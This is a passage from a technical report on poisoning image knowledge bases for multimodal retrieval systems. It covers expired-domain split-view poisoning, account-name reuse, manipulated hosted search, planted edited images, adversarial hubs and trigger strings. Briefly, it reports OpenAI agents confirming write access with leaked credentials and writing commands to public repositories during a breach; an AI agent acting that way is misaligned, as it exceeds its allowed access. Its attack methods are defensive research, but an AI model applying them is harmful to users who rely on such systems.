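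Users can take the opposite approach on their own machines. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that blocks every import except those on a list of safe ones. It may also reject a harmless file with an unusual import, but when the file comes from a stranger, that is usually better than loading a malicious one.

A scan also protects only people who see the result. According to Protect AI, no warning appears when a program loads a flagged model or a dataset that ClamAV has flagged. Protect AI sells a scanner, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, and Hugging Face may have closed it since. The claim is easy to test because Hugging Face's documentation links to a repository of sample files that its scanners flag. If the gap remains, it matters a great deal for knowledge bases, because programs often download them automatically.

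Hugging Face datasets could once include a Python script that ran on the user's machine during loading. According to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the site had to disable its online viewer for such datasets because some people were abusing it. Version 4.0.0 of the company's `datasets` library then removed support for the scripts, so publishers now have to use plain data formats, such as CSV or Parquet, for their datasets to load with the current library.

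Some users have gone back to older versions of the library, which still run dataset scripts. When one of them asked how to load a script-based dataset, a reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* suggested installing a version older than 4.0.0. That works, but it also lets any dataset downloaded later run a script.

### Why a safe file can contain a harmful image

Suppose someone uploads an image knowledge base containing the entry from Liu and colleagues that links the White House to the name "Buckingham Palace". The entry is an ordinary photograph and a line of text. A scanner would mark it as safe because it contains no program and matches no known malware. That result is correct as far as malware is concerned, since opening the files does nothing to the user's machine.

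Whether an entry causes harm depends on things the platform doesn't know, such as the user's questions, the encoder, the other entries in the collection and the generator. A platform could test each collection with a common retriever and a list of likely questions, but an attacker could run the same test in advance and adjust the entries until they passed. The list also wouldn't include a trigger like "VasWiW", the string from Luo and colleagues' planted pictures.

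A file of embeddings is even harder for a scanner to check. The RDM accepts vectors that match no real image, and its script rescales each retrieved embedding to length 1, so a vector stored with a suspicious length would have a normal one when it reached the generator.

Platforms could more easily look for entries that are wrong whatever the user asks, for example by recomputing a sample of the embeddings from the source images or flagging captions that don't fit their pictures. Hugging Face's documented malware and pickle scans do neither. Platforms that recomputed embeddings would have to decide whether to reject legitimate releases that have no source images, such as afiaka87's synthetic embeddings.

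### What the documentation records

On Hugging Face, publishers describe what a collection is supposed to contain in a dataset card, the page that visitors see first. A good card names the sources, the selection rules and the known problems. For the RDM databases, stating the number of entries would have settled which version of OpenImages the 11-gigabyte file contains.

Other formats let programs read the information that cards give to people. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and has a field for each file's SHA-256 checksum, so software can check a download. SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, and both can now include datasets. A company that lists its image knowledge base in its bills of materials can quickly find the affected products when someone reports a bad entry.

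These records depend on the honesty and care of whoever fills them in. A malicious publisher can write an excellent dataset card and enter the correct checksum of a poisoned file. Documentation still helps against a careful attacker because it gives others specific claims to test, such as which images the embeddings came from and which version of CLIP produced them.

### What official guidance asks of the user

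In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. It covers data that organisations use to train or operate AI systems, which includes image knowledge bases. The agencies recommend reliable sources, records of where data came from, checksums, and digital signatures on revisions. They also say an organisation should verify, as far as possible, that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and should consider asking the provider to certify this.

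That is hard to do for 20 million image crops. At one second per picture, a person working eight hours a day would need almost two years to look at them all, and would still miss small edits. A provider's certificate would help only if the provider had a better method. The advice on checksums and signatures is much easier to follow, but users can't follow it if the publisher offers neither.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in 2025, takes a more descriptive approach, classifying attacks and discussing what is known about defences. For training data collected from the web, it suggests that publishers provide cryptographic hashes and that users verify them. The same measure would suit a retrieval database, but in both cases it can't detect anything wrong in the original data.

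OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, addresses knowledge bases more directly. In an entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models, it advises developers to accept data only from trusted and verified sources and to audit the knowledge base regularly for hidden code and poisoning. The entry's best-known example is a job application with hidden instructions in white text on a white background. Developers can find such instructions by extracting the document's text, but this check would not detect a misleading photograph, which contains no hidden text.

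MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes both publishing poisoned datasets and poisoning RAG systems. It is most useful to security teams deciding which attacks to prepare for. Its countermeasures include verifying files before use and recording where data came from, much as the agencies recommend.

None of these four documents is legally binding on a company that downloads an image knowledge base. A customer can make parts of them binding through a contract, for example by requiring a supplier to sign its databases or list them in a bill of materials. A contract can also require the supplier to check the images themselves, but the two sides then have to agree on a test.

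## How the contents can change between release and use

Even if a publisher checks every image before release, users may receive different ones. Many collections contain only links to images on other people's websites, and those images can change. Someone can also take over the publisher's name or account, or break into the platform that stores the files. With hosted search, the operator can change the results at any time, and the customer has no earlier copy to compare them with.

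### Links to pictures on other people's websites

Publishers release LAION and most other large public collections of web images as lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. They do this because billions of images take up hundreds of terabytes and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. The captions stay as they were at release, but whoever controls an address can change the picture that users download from it.

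An attacker can gain that control cheaply by buying an expired domain name. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different pictures at the same address. The attacker needs no access to the dataset, only the public list of links.

In May and August 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets to see which had expired, then checked which of the expired ones a registrar was offering for sale. The table shows six of the ten datasets. The image counts in brackets are the percentages multiplied by each dataset's size.

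| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% (3,900) | 0.32% (190) |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% (34,000) | 0.08% (2,600) |
| CC12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% (140,000) | 0.12% (14,000) |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% (2.9 million) | 0.05% (200,000) |
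| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% (11 million) | 0.10% (750,000) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% (6.7 million) | 0.01% (230,000) |

At July 2023 prices, spending $60 a year on expired domains would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. These figures are three to four years old. Older datasets tended to have more expired domains, so the share of images open to this kind of control has probably grown for lists that nobody has updated. The cost could have risen or fallen, since speculators also buy expired domains, and buying from them is often slow and expensive.

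A newly released list of image links isn't necessarily safe. When Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, an attacker could already have bought enough expired domains for $1,000 to control 0.1% of its images. Collecting the links had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected early had expired by then.

The team bought six domains for each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded from these lists. They answered each request with an error message instead of a picture, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks and found none. One domain in CC3M fit the pattern of an attack, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Such advertisements could still spoil a knowledge base, because a search of the original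 captions would return them instead of the original pictures.

Carlini and colleagues studied attacks on training, which need many bad images. They poisoned 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, and a model trained on it misclassified the chosen picture 60% of the time. In retrieval, one picture can be enough if the search returns it. The harder part is finding a useful picture on a domain that is for sale. If links to expired domains were spread evenly through LAION-400M, a search that returned ten links would include at least one link to an expired domain about 7% of the time (1 − 0.9929¹⁰), and many of those domains wouldn't be for sale. An attacker interested in a single question would therefore usually fail, but an attacker willing to settle for any of several hundred questions would probably find some they could target.

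The search returns a replacement picture for the same queries as the original if it compares those queries with the captions in the list or with embeddings that the publisher computed from the original pictures, because neither changes when the picture is replaced. The attack is harder if users compute their own embeddings from the pictures they download, because the replacement picture itself then has to match the query.

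The user sees nothing unusual, and opening the link in a browser may not reveal the change, because a website can send different pictures to different visitors. Of the requests to the purchased domains, 77% carried a label for the same outdated version of Firefox. This was the default label of img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading these lists. An attacker could have sent the misleading picture only to visitors with that label and the original to everyone else.

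### Why hashes also reject harmless pictures

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a hash of each image to the list. The publisher computes H(x) from the original file x. The user's program downloads a file x′ from the same address and keeps it only if

H(x′) = H(x)

After the team contacted the publishers, six of the ten datasets, including CC12M and LAION-400M, released SHA-256 hashes of their images. The team also added an option to img2dataset to check them. But three similar datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also protect only users who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two face datasets, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

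Checking each image against its published SHA-256 hash catches any replacement, provided the publisher computed the hash before the attacker took over the address. The check also rejects many images that nobody has tampered with, because a website changes a file's bytes, and therefore its hash, whenever it shrinks a photograph or saves it again with stronger compression. The program can't distinguish these changes from the substitution of a different picture.

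Rejecting every image that no longer matches its original hash can remove much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those available, and almost all of them were probably harmless.

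Such a loss shrinks the knowledge base and can also make searches return irrelevant images. In the earlier example, deleting images A and B made the search return C, which had nothing to do with the query. Strict hash checks could similarly remove every good picture of a rare subject and leave the generator with an irrelevant one.

A perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same when a picture is only resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes one for each image. However, an attacker can adjust a misleading picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

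Comparing CLIP embeddings involves a similar compromise, because a lower similarity threshold would reject fewer harmless pictures but leave an attacker more room to alter images. The team used this method to look for changes in LAION-400M, for which they had embeddings but no original files. They counted a picture as changed if its cosine similarity with the original was below 0.99. By August 2022, nine months after the first copy, 183 million images, about 45% of the collection, had changed by that measure.

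Publishers can avoid the problem by distributing the images or embeddings themselves, as the RDM laboratory does with its embeddings. But a file can preserve a change that was online only briefly. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular copies of its articles, and an attacker who knows when the copying program will reach a page can edit it just beforehand. Editors may undo the change within the hour, but the published copy will still contain it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning and estimated that it could have affected 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, ignoring bans on vandals and limits on how fast one person can edit.

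The estimate covers edits to article text, so it is weak evidence of how easily someone could replace pictures. A knowledge base that takes its captions from such a copy could still pick up false ones, and a hash wouldn't reveal them because the publisher would have computed it from the altered page. Waiting would help more than a hash. The team calculated that holding each page for a day instead of five minutes, then applying trusted editors' corrections, would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

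### A familiar name with a new owner

Programs usually fetch a collection from Hugging Face by a two-part name, made up of the publisher's account name and the repository name. If the publisher deletes the account, someone else can register the same account name and recreate the repository. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this with models. Datasets use the same kind of name, so the method would probably work for an image knowledge base too.

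If the publisher deleted the old account, programs that request the collection fail with a "not found" error until an attacker recreates the repository. A user could easily mistake the recovery for the end of an outage.

A change in contents is harder to notice when it follows a transfer between accounts. Suppose a laboratory moves its image database to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker registers the old name and uploads a database there, the redirect stops and the same programs fetch the attacker's files without showing an error.

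Saraf and Balassiano found models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers after the publishers had deleted their accounts. On each service, they took over one abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing a hidden program, which gave them access to the machine that ran the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. A knowledge base of ordinary pictures wouldn't give an attacker that kind of access, but it could still mislead the generator.

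Google now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and stops customers from deploying them through Vertex AI. This doesn't protect people who download directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano reported in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained.

Pinning a revision defeats the attack. The attacker's repository won't contain the commit that the user's program requests, so the download fails. If the attacker uploads the original history to get around this, the pinned commit still holds the original files. However, the user must have recorded the commit while the real publisher owned the name, and pinning doesn't keep the collection available if the original disappears. Saraf and Balassiano therefore also recommend keeping a private copy.

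An attacker can also use the publisher's real account. Programs that upload files to Hugging Face authenticate with an access token, which works like a password, and people sometimes publish these tokens by accident. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how one of its AI agents found 14 user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that the accounts had write access. The harm someone could do with such a token depends on what the account publishes and how many people download it.

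An attacker with a stolen token can add a new version under the publisher's real name. Users who always fetch the latest version receive it automatically, and the only visible sign may be an extra entry in the commit history. Pinning a revision also protects users from this attack, as does a signature, provided the publisher keeps the signing key somewhere the token doesn't give access to and users refuse unsigned updates.

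### A break-in at the hosting platform

Someone who controls the platform can change the files and everything the site displays about them, including dates, checksums and commit history. Pinning to a commit then works only if the user's software recomputes the hashes after the download, as Git does, because the platform can send different files in response to a request for that commit. A checksum or signing key from a separate source is safer.

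The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 probably didn't alter any image database that people were using. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the files that OpenAI's agents are known to have written to public dataset repositories mainly held commands and copied data. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of Hugging Face's later account, the company found no database changes made from the machines it examined, but this doesn't rule out changes from other machines.

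### Hosted search and results that leave no copy

A dishonest operator of a hosted search service, or anyone who has broken into the operator's system, can tamper with results without altering the collection. The search program can return a misleading image only to one customer or only for certain search words, and return normal results otherwise. It can also stop doing so after a single request. A downloaded database, by contrast, stays on the user's disk, where someone can examine it after a suspicious output.

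The operator also has an easier task than someone who plants a picture in a downloaded database, because the operator can put a picture at the top of the results even if it isn't among the entries closest to the query. In the earlier example of 100 targeted questions, the retriever returned the poisoned image for 80, and the generator gave the intended answer for 60 of those. If an operator delivered the image for all 100 questions and the generator gave the intended answer at the same rate, the attack would succeed for 75.

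Customers with the same version of CLIP as the service can embed each returned picture and confirm its similarity to the query. This catches a picture that doesn't match the request at all, but it can't show whether a better match was left out. With images A, B and C and k = 1, an operator could return B with its correct score of 0.77, and the customer wouldn't know that A had scored 0.94.

Carlini and colleagues point out that their proposed hashes protect users only if the publisher gives everyone the same list, and a compromised publisher could give some users a different one. They suggest public logs like those for website certificates, where site owners can spot certificates they never requested. If a publisher entered every version of a dataset in such a log, users could compare what they received with the log.

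A hosted search service could adapt this idea. The operator would publish a single hash of the whole database, then send each result with a chain of hashes connecting it to the published one. For 20 million entries, the chain would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes with SHA-256. The customer could then verify that a picture belonged to the published database and that the operator hadn't made it up for that request. But B would also pass this test, because it is in the database. Proving that A was the closest match would require a more elaborate proof of the search itself, or a local copy of the embeddings, which customers chose hosted search to avoid.

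A simpler test is to send the same query from two unrelated accounts and compare the results. Differences are worth investigating but don't prove manipulation, since the operator may have updated the collection between the two requests. Matching results are weak evidence of honesty, because a search program that manipulates results only when a query contains a rare trigger such as "VasWiW" would pass unless the tester typed it.

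Services that return links expose customers to changes at two points. With the clip-retrieval tool, for example, the operator chooses the link and the website's owner chooses the picture it leads to. A system that fetches the picture for each request can receive a good one today and a bad one tomorrow from the same link. Customers can limit this risk by saving each picture the first time they use it, along with the query and the date. Later requests can use the saved copy, and if an output looks wrong, the customer can check which picture the generator received.

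## How a poisoned database misleads a system whose retriever is clean

A user who pins a revision and checks every hash can still install a knowledge base that someone poisoned before the publisher computed the hashes. If that user takes CLIP directly from OpenAI and runs an unaltered generator, the database is the only faulty part of the system. Several groups have measured how much harm a poisoned database can do by itself.

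Published success rates range from about 15% to 100%, largely because some experiments made both retrieval and generation much easier for the attacker than others did.

### The retrieval and generation conditions

Liu and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem:

maximise over P: (1/M) Σ_i 1[ VLM(Q_i, R(Q_i, D ∪ P)) = A_i ]

Here Q_i is one of M target queries, and A_i is the answer the attacker chose for it. D is the original database and P is the set of planted entries, so the user installs D ∪ P. R returns the k entries most similar to the query, and VLM is the vision-language model that answers it. The bracket is 1 when the answer matches A_i and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate.

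This is hard to solve directly. A planted entry either makes the top k or misses it, so a slight improvement to the entry usually leaves the score unchanged and gives the attacker no hint about what to change next. Liu and colleagues therefore work with two conditions on each planted entry p:

Retrieval: sim( f(Q), f(p) ) > sim( f(Q), f(d) ) for every entry d in D

Generation: VLM(Q, p) = A

The function f computes the embedding. The first condition requires p to be more similar to the query than any genuine entry. The second requires the model to give the attacker's answer when p is the only entry it receives. Liu and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but the first isn't strictly necessary, because a planted entry that ranks third still reaches the generator if k is 3. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success either, because an entry that works alone may fail when the model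 also receives genuine entries.

In the earlier example with images A, B and C, suppose an attacker plants a fourth image, X, at 5 degrees from the query.

| Image | Angle | Cosine with the query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (planted) | 5° | 0.996 | 1 |
| A | 20° | 0.94 | 2 |
| B | 40° | 0.77 | 3 |
| C | 100° | −0.17 | 4 |

With k = 1, the generator now receives only X, and with k = 2 it receives X and A. The retriever is working correctly, because X is the closest entry. X also affects similar queries. The halfway point between X and A is 12.5 degrees, so a query at 12 degrees returns X and a query at 13 degrees returns A.

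X does no harm just by ranking first. If it is an accurate photograph of a rooster, it may even improve the answer to a question about roosters. It becomes harmful if it shows the wrong number of toes and the model counts them.

### Planted pairs of images and text

Attackers have the most options when the system passes both an image and its text to the generator. Liu and colleagues planted five poisoned image-text pairs for each of 50 target queries in InfoSeek, a database of 481,782 pairs. All 250 together would make up only 0.05% of the database. The retriever was a version of CLIP adapted to search for image-text pairs, and the generator received the top three results.

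The attack succeeded on an average of 98% of queries across eight vision-language models, and on every query for two of them. The share of correct answers fell from 94% to 2%. On a second database of 335,135 pairs, the average success rate was 94%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from around 2024, so these figures may not hold for current models.

The 98% also depends on the generous assumption that the attacker knows which photograph the user will submit. Each planted pair contained the same photograph as the target query, which made the match nearly perfect. An attacker who expects questions about the White House can't know which photograph a tourist will upload. The assumption is more realistic when many users submit the same picture, such as a manufacturer's photograph of a product.

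A second version of the attack used a generated image that matched its false text, so a moderator comparing the two would see nothing wrong. The attacker then changed the pixels slightly to bring the pair closer to the query. This step required access to the retriever. The attack succeeded for 90% of the InfoSeek queries on average.

When Liu and colleagues planted false pairs without adapting them to the query, the search returned only 1% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 94% of the questions correctly. A large database therefore gives some protection against poisoning that isn't adapted to the query, because a false entry has to outrank every genuine entry on the subject.

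The attack's success also depends on the number of planted pairs. When the generator received three entries, five planted pairs were enough to supply all of them. When it received more than five, some had to be genuine, and the success rate of the stealthier version dropped sharply. The version with the user's own photograph stayed above 80%. With ten planted pairs per query, both versions stayed close to 100% for every number of entries Liu and colleagues tried.

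One poisoned entry can be enough to mislead the system. In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a single sample for a target query and also designed a version that affects a whole class of queries. The second version is probably more practical because the attacker doesn't have to guess the exact question. According to Liang and colleagues, the attack relies on planted text that instructs the generator, so it does little in a system that passes only the image to the generator.

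In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied text-only questions, which the retriever compares with the images in the database. For each question, the attacker adds one plausible false caption and one generated image to match it. On the MultimodalQA benchmark, the model gave the attacker's answer to as many as 46.4% of the questions when the attacker had no access to the system. The figure rose to 56.8% when the attacker had access to the retriever and could also adjust the image's pixels. The models answering the questions, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, are even older than most of those Liu and colleagues tested.

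On a second benchmark, WebQA, Ha and colleagues got a planted pair into the results for 99.8% of the questions, but the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. They point out that the generator received two entries here, so a genuine one could correct the false one. The low figure also reflects a weak generator, which answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly before the attack.

### Planted document pages

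Some systems store each page of a report or manual as an image, because extracting only the text would lose charts and tables. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted one page image in databases of 1,000 and 1,538 pages. They used three generators with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025.

In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the retriever and the generator and adjusts the pixels of an unrelated page until both conditions hold for one question. With CLIP as the retriever, the planted page ranked first in every run on the smaller database. With ColPali and GME, two newer retrievers better suited to documents, it ranked first in 40% to 80% of runs. These percentages are rough because each is based on only five runs with different starting pages.

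Shereen and colleagues found that pages adjusted for one set of models never ranked first when tested on entirely different models. Pages that commercial models generated for the attack did better, but a page could rank first without changing the answer much. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pages ranked first in 60% to 100% of runs, but the similarity between the generator's answer and the attacker's was only 0.40 to 0.55, about the same as the 0.46 for pages adjusted for other models. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only 20% to 40% of runs, but the similarity was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 when the generator received them.

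Ha and colleagues, by contrast, found that images adjusted for CLIP still worked with two related retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The starting images probably explain much of the difference. Ha and colleagues started from pictures that already suited the question, while Shereen and colleagues started from pages unrelated to it. A relevant picture can match the query in any good retriever without relying on pixel changes, which exploit the peculiarities of a single retriever.

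### Planted images with no text

In the attack by Liang and colleagues, the planted images are retrieved only because they are relevant to the question. The attacker plants one image per question, controls no text and has no access to the retriever, the captioning model or the generator. Each image is a real picture in which an editing model has changed the detail that decides the answer. For example, when the question is what Rembrandt holds in his *Self-Portrait as Saint Paul*, the edited picture shows him holding a sword instead of a book.

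An edited image keeps most of the original picture, so the search retrieves it much as it would the original. Liang and colleagues compared 180 edited images with their originals. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the pairs using image embeddings and for 88.3% using caption embeddings.

For the main test they drew 1,260 questions from WebQA, spread evenly over nine kinds of edit. They planted the edited images in collections of everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, and the generator received only the top result. The table shows how often the top result was the planted image in COCO collections of three sizes.

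| What the search compares with the question | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 30,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings from CLIP | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| Image embeddings from SigLIP | 92.6% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Image embeddings from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% |
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% |

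The newest image retriever returned the planted image most often, the reverse of what Shereen and colleagues found. Both results make sense, because a better retriever is harder to fool with pixel changes but also more reliably matches an edited Rembrandt to a question about Rembrandt. Upgrading the retriever therefore helps against pixel-change attacks but makes attacks that plant edited images of the right subject slightly easier.

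The rates fall as the collection grows because more images could rank first. CLIP's rate fell by 14 points when the collection grew tenfold, and by another 8 when the collection then tripled. If it kept falling at either pace, it would be between 20% and 27% in a database of 20 million images, the size of the OpenImages crops in the RDM paper. The same calculation gives 57% to 67% for the Qwen retriever. These projections are crude because the result depends less on the total number of images than on how many show the same subject.

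That is also the main weakness of the experiment. Many of the questions are about a particular thing, such as the gutters of the Bull & Stirrup pub in Chester, and a collection of everyday photographs is unlikely to include it. Liang and colleagues don't say whether they also put the original photographs in the database. If they left them out, the retriever had few relevant images to choose from besides the edited ones, and the reported rates are higher than they would be for a database that contains genuine pictures of the same pub.

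With 30,000 images in the collection, the whole attack succeeded for 40.2% to 65.4% of the questions, depending on the collection, the search method and the generator. The six generators include Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, so these results are much better evidence about recent models than the earlier experiments. The choice of generator made little difference. On COCO, with the captions least favourable to the attacker, success ranged only from 40.2% to 42.9% across all six.

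Retrieval and generation seem nearly independent. The lowest retrieval rate was 57.2%, and Qwen3.6-Plus gave the attacker's answer 69.6% of the time when it received the planted image. Multiplying the two gives 39.8%, close to the lowest measured overall success rate of 40.2%.

The automatic check that removed unsuitable images before the test raised these rates. On a sample of 180, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer 73.9% of the time with the check and 60.0% without it. Gemma 4-31B was also used as the judge, but this seems to be a smaller problem because its judgements of 120 answers agreed closely with people's (Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

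The table compares the four experiments for which success or retrieval rates are available.

| Experiment | What the attacker plants for each question | Collection | Generators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Five image-text pairs | 481,782 pairs | Eight models from around 2024 | 98% on average |
| Ha and colleagues | One image-text pair | Images from the MultimodalQA benchmark | LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat | Up to 46.4% without access to the retriever, 56.8% with it |
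| Shereen and colleagues | One page image | 1,000 pages | Three small models from 2025 | Ranked first in 40% to 100% of runs, with full access |
| Liang and colleagues | One image | 30,000 photographs | Six models from 2025 and 2026 | 40.2% to 65.4% |

The lower figures in the last row aren't evidence that newer models are safer, because Liu and colleagues gave their attacker five entries, control of the text and a copy of the user's photograph.

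Some kinds of edit worked much better than others. When the generator received the planted image, it gave the attacker's answer for 86.9% of colour changes and 83.0% of replaced objects, but only 58.0% of changes in number and 53.9% of changes in position. Liang and colleagues suggest that the less successful edits require more exact reasoning about space or quantity. The rooster's toes would then be one of the harder targets, and a product's colour one of the easier ones.

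### When the model already has the right answer

A false image might succeed only because the model has no other information. Ha and colleagues couldn't test this, since they kept only questions that both of their models had answered wrongly without retrieval. Liang and colleagues first asked each generator the question without an image, then looked at the questions it had answered correctly. They define the poison override rate as

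P( VLM(Q, X) = A | VLM(Q) is correct )

which is the share of those questions for which the model switches to the attacker's answer A after it receives the planted image X. The average over the six generators was 62.4%, with a range from 59.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 65.1% for Kimi-K2.6. For questions the models had answered wrongly without an image, the reported averages imply a rate of about 77%. Knowing the answer helped, but not much.

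However, the instructions in this test were to answer based on the retrieved image, so a model that recalled the right answer but still described the picture was following them. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, because questions such as whether a coin has an odd or even number of stars have only two possible answers. A sensible person might also trust a photograph over memory about the colour of a pub's gutters, since the owner could have repainted them.

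The 62.4% figure is therefore a fair estimate for a system that tells its model to rely on retrieved images, as many do. It is weaker evidence that false images override a model's prior knowledge. Repeating the test with an instruction to report any conflict between the image and prior knowledge would show whether the images have that effect or the model is only following the instruction to rely on them.

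Telling models to distrust images would also reduce the benefit of accurate ones, because the model has no simple way to tell an accurate image from an edited one. In the same experiment, accurate images raised the share of correct answers from 49.3% to 83.6%.

### Images that surface for many queries

An adversarial hub is a planted entry that the search returns for many unrelated queries. Hubs are possible in CLIP's embedding space because texts and images form separate clusters. Genuine images are all fairly far from any text query, so a planted image whose embedding lies among the texts can be closer to almost every query than the correct image is.

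A single vector can be fairly close to many queries even if the queries are only slightly similar to one another. Suppose a large number of query embeddings, each of length 1, have an average cosine of ρ with one another. A vector pointing at the centre of the cluster then has an average cosine of about √ρ with the queries. If ρ is above about 0.10, this average exceeds 0.32, the highest average cosine that Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues measured between prompts and generated pictures. Text queries that form a distinct cluster probably have a ρ well above 0.10.

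Ha and colleagues built such images with access to the retriever. Planting five of them cut the share of questions for which the search returned the right image from 83.2% to 1.6% on MultimodalQA, and from 60.3% to zero on WebQA. The researchers seem to have tuned the images on the test questions, which makes the drop larger than it would be for new questions. The images also worked less well with other retrievers.

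Shereen and colleagues held back a fifth of their questions for testing. With CLIP, a single planted page ranked first for 90% to 98% of these new questions. With ColPali and GME, it never ranked first but reached the top five for up to 19% of them. They attribute the difference to the gap between texts and images, which is wide in CLIP and small in the two newer retrievers. CLIP also retrieved these documents poorly even before the attack, ranking a relevant page first for only 21% of the questions.

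The RDMs and many other image generators still use CLIP, so they remain exposed. The attack is especially easy for a publisher who distributes embeddings instead of images, because they can add the central vector directly to the file without a corresponding image. However, a hub that affects everything is easy to notice, because a user who gets the same odd result from three unrelated prompts will soon look for the cause.

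A hub for one topic would be harder to detect, because users who asked about anything else would see normal results. When Shereen and colleagues aimed a page at five related questions, it ranked first for 80% to 88% of them with CLIP and for 12% to 24% with the newer retrievers. Someone who wanted to influence answers about one election or product could accept those rates.

### When the attacker is the provider

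Most of these experiments assume an outsider who can only add a few entries. Liu and colleagues' attacker can't see the database, and Ha and colleagues' attacker can't alter existing entries. Shereen and colleagues mention insiders who can modify a company's documents, but their experiments still add only one page. None of these experiments tests a malicious provider who controls the whole collection, so the effects of that control must be inferred.

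A provider with the finished database and a public copy of CLIP can check the retrieval condition by running any likely question and seeing whether the planted image comes first. In the example, the provider would know that X has to beat image A's score of 0.94, which an outsider would have to guess.

Deleting entries makes it much easier for a planted image to rank first. While A is in the database, the planted image has to lie within 20 degrees of the query. If the provider deletes A and B, the closest remaining entry is C, and any planted image within 100 degrees ranks first. The provider could then use an unedited photograph of the wrong building, even if it doesn't closely match the query.

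A provider could also replace a genuine photograph with an edited copy. In Liang and colleagues' design, the copy has nearly the same embedding, so the search would return it about as often as it returned the original. If retrieval never failed, the success rate would equal the generation rate, which averaged 69.8% in their test. Controlling the database can't raise the success rate above that for the same images and generators if each query returns only one image.

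The provider has another advantage when the generator receives several entries, because it can leave out the genuine entry, which probably protected some of Ha and colleagues' questions, and fill every place with entries that agree with one another. Liu and colleagues' results with ten planted pairs suggest that this would work, though they added entries without removing any.

The provider can also do harm just by deleting images, such as every picture of a rare bird. Deletion gives the provider less control over the outcome than planting an image does, but an inspector who looked at every picture in the database would find nothing false, and would notice the gap only if they knew what should be there.

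For RDMs, an attacker can meet the two conditions independently. One embedding normally has to both match the query and guide the generator, which limits what an attacker can store in it. With the ArtBench files, a provider could avoid this limit by exploiting the mismatch described earlier, because the search uses the index while the generator uses the separately stored embeddings.

Even a provider does not know which generator users will choose, how many entries they will retrieve, or exactly how they will word their questions. Users who add their own photographs may restore competing images that the provider removed, and users who test a common subject will notice if its pictures are gone. The provider's best targets are therefore subjects that few people test and few users have pictures of.

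### Secret triggers in image generators

The success rates so far come from systems that answer questions. The generation condition is looser for an image generator, because the output only has to resemble the planted picture. An RDM in neighbours-only mode largely meets this condition by design, since the generator receives only the embeddings of the retrieved images. The retriever determines whether an attacker can also hide the effect behind a trigger.

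Luo and colleagues plant pictures in an image collection to catch people who copy it. A standard retriever finds these pictures when a prompt contains a secret string such as "VasWiW", so the collection's owner only needs to send prompts to the suspected system and look at the results. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, whose backdoor attack on RDMs uses a specially trained retriever and who claim that a trigger fails with a clean one.

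The string works because it is visible in the picture, and CLIP can match written words with an image that shows them. The picture therefore really does match the prompt. The random letters also help the attack against systems that search only after a failed first attempt, because a generator is unlikely to draw a satisfactory picture for "VasWiW" by itself.

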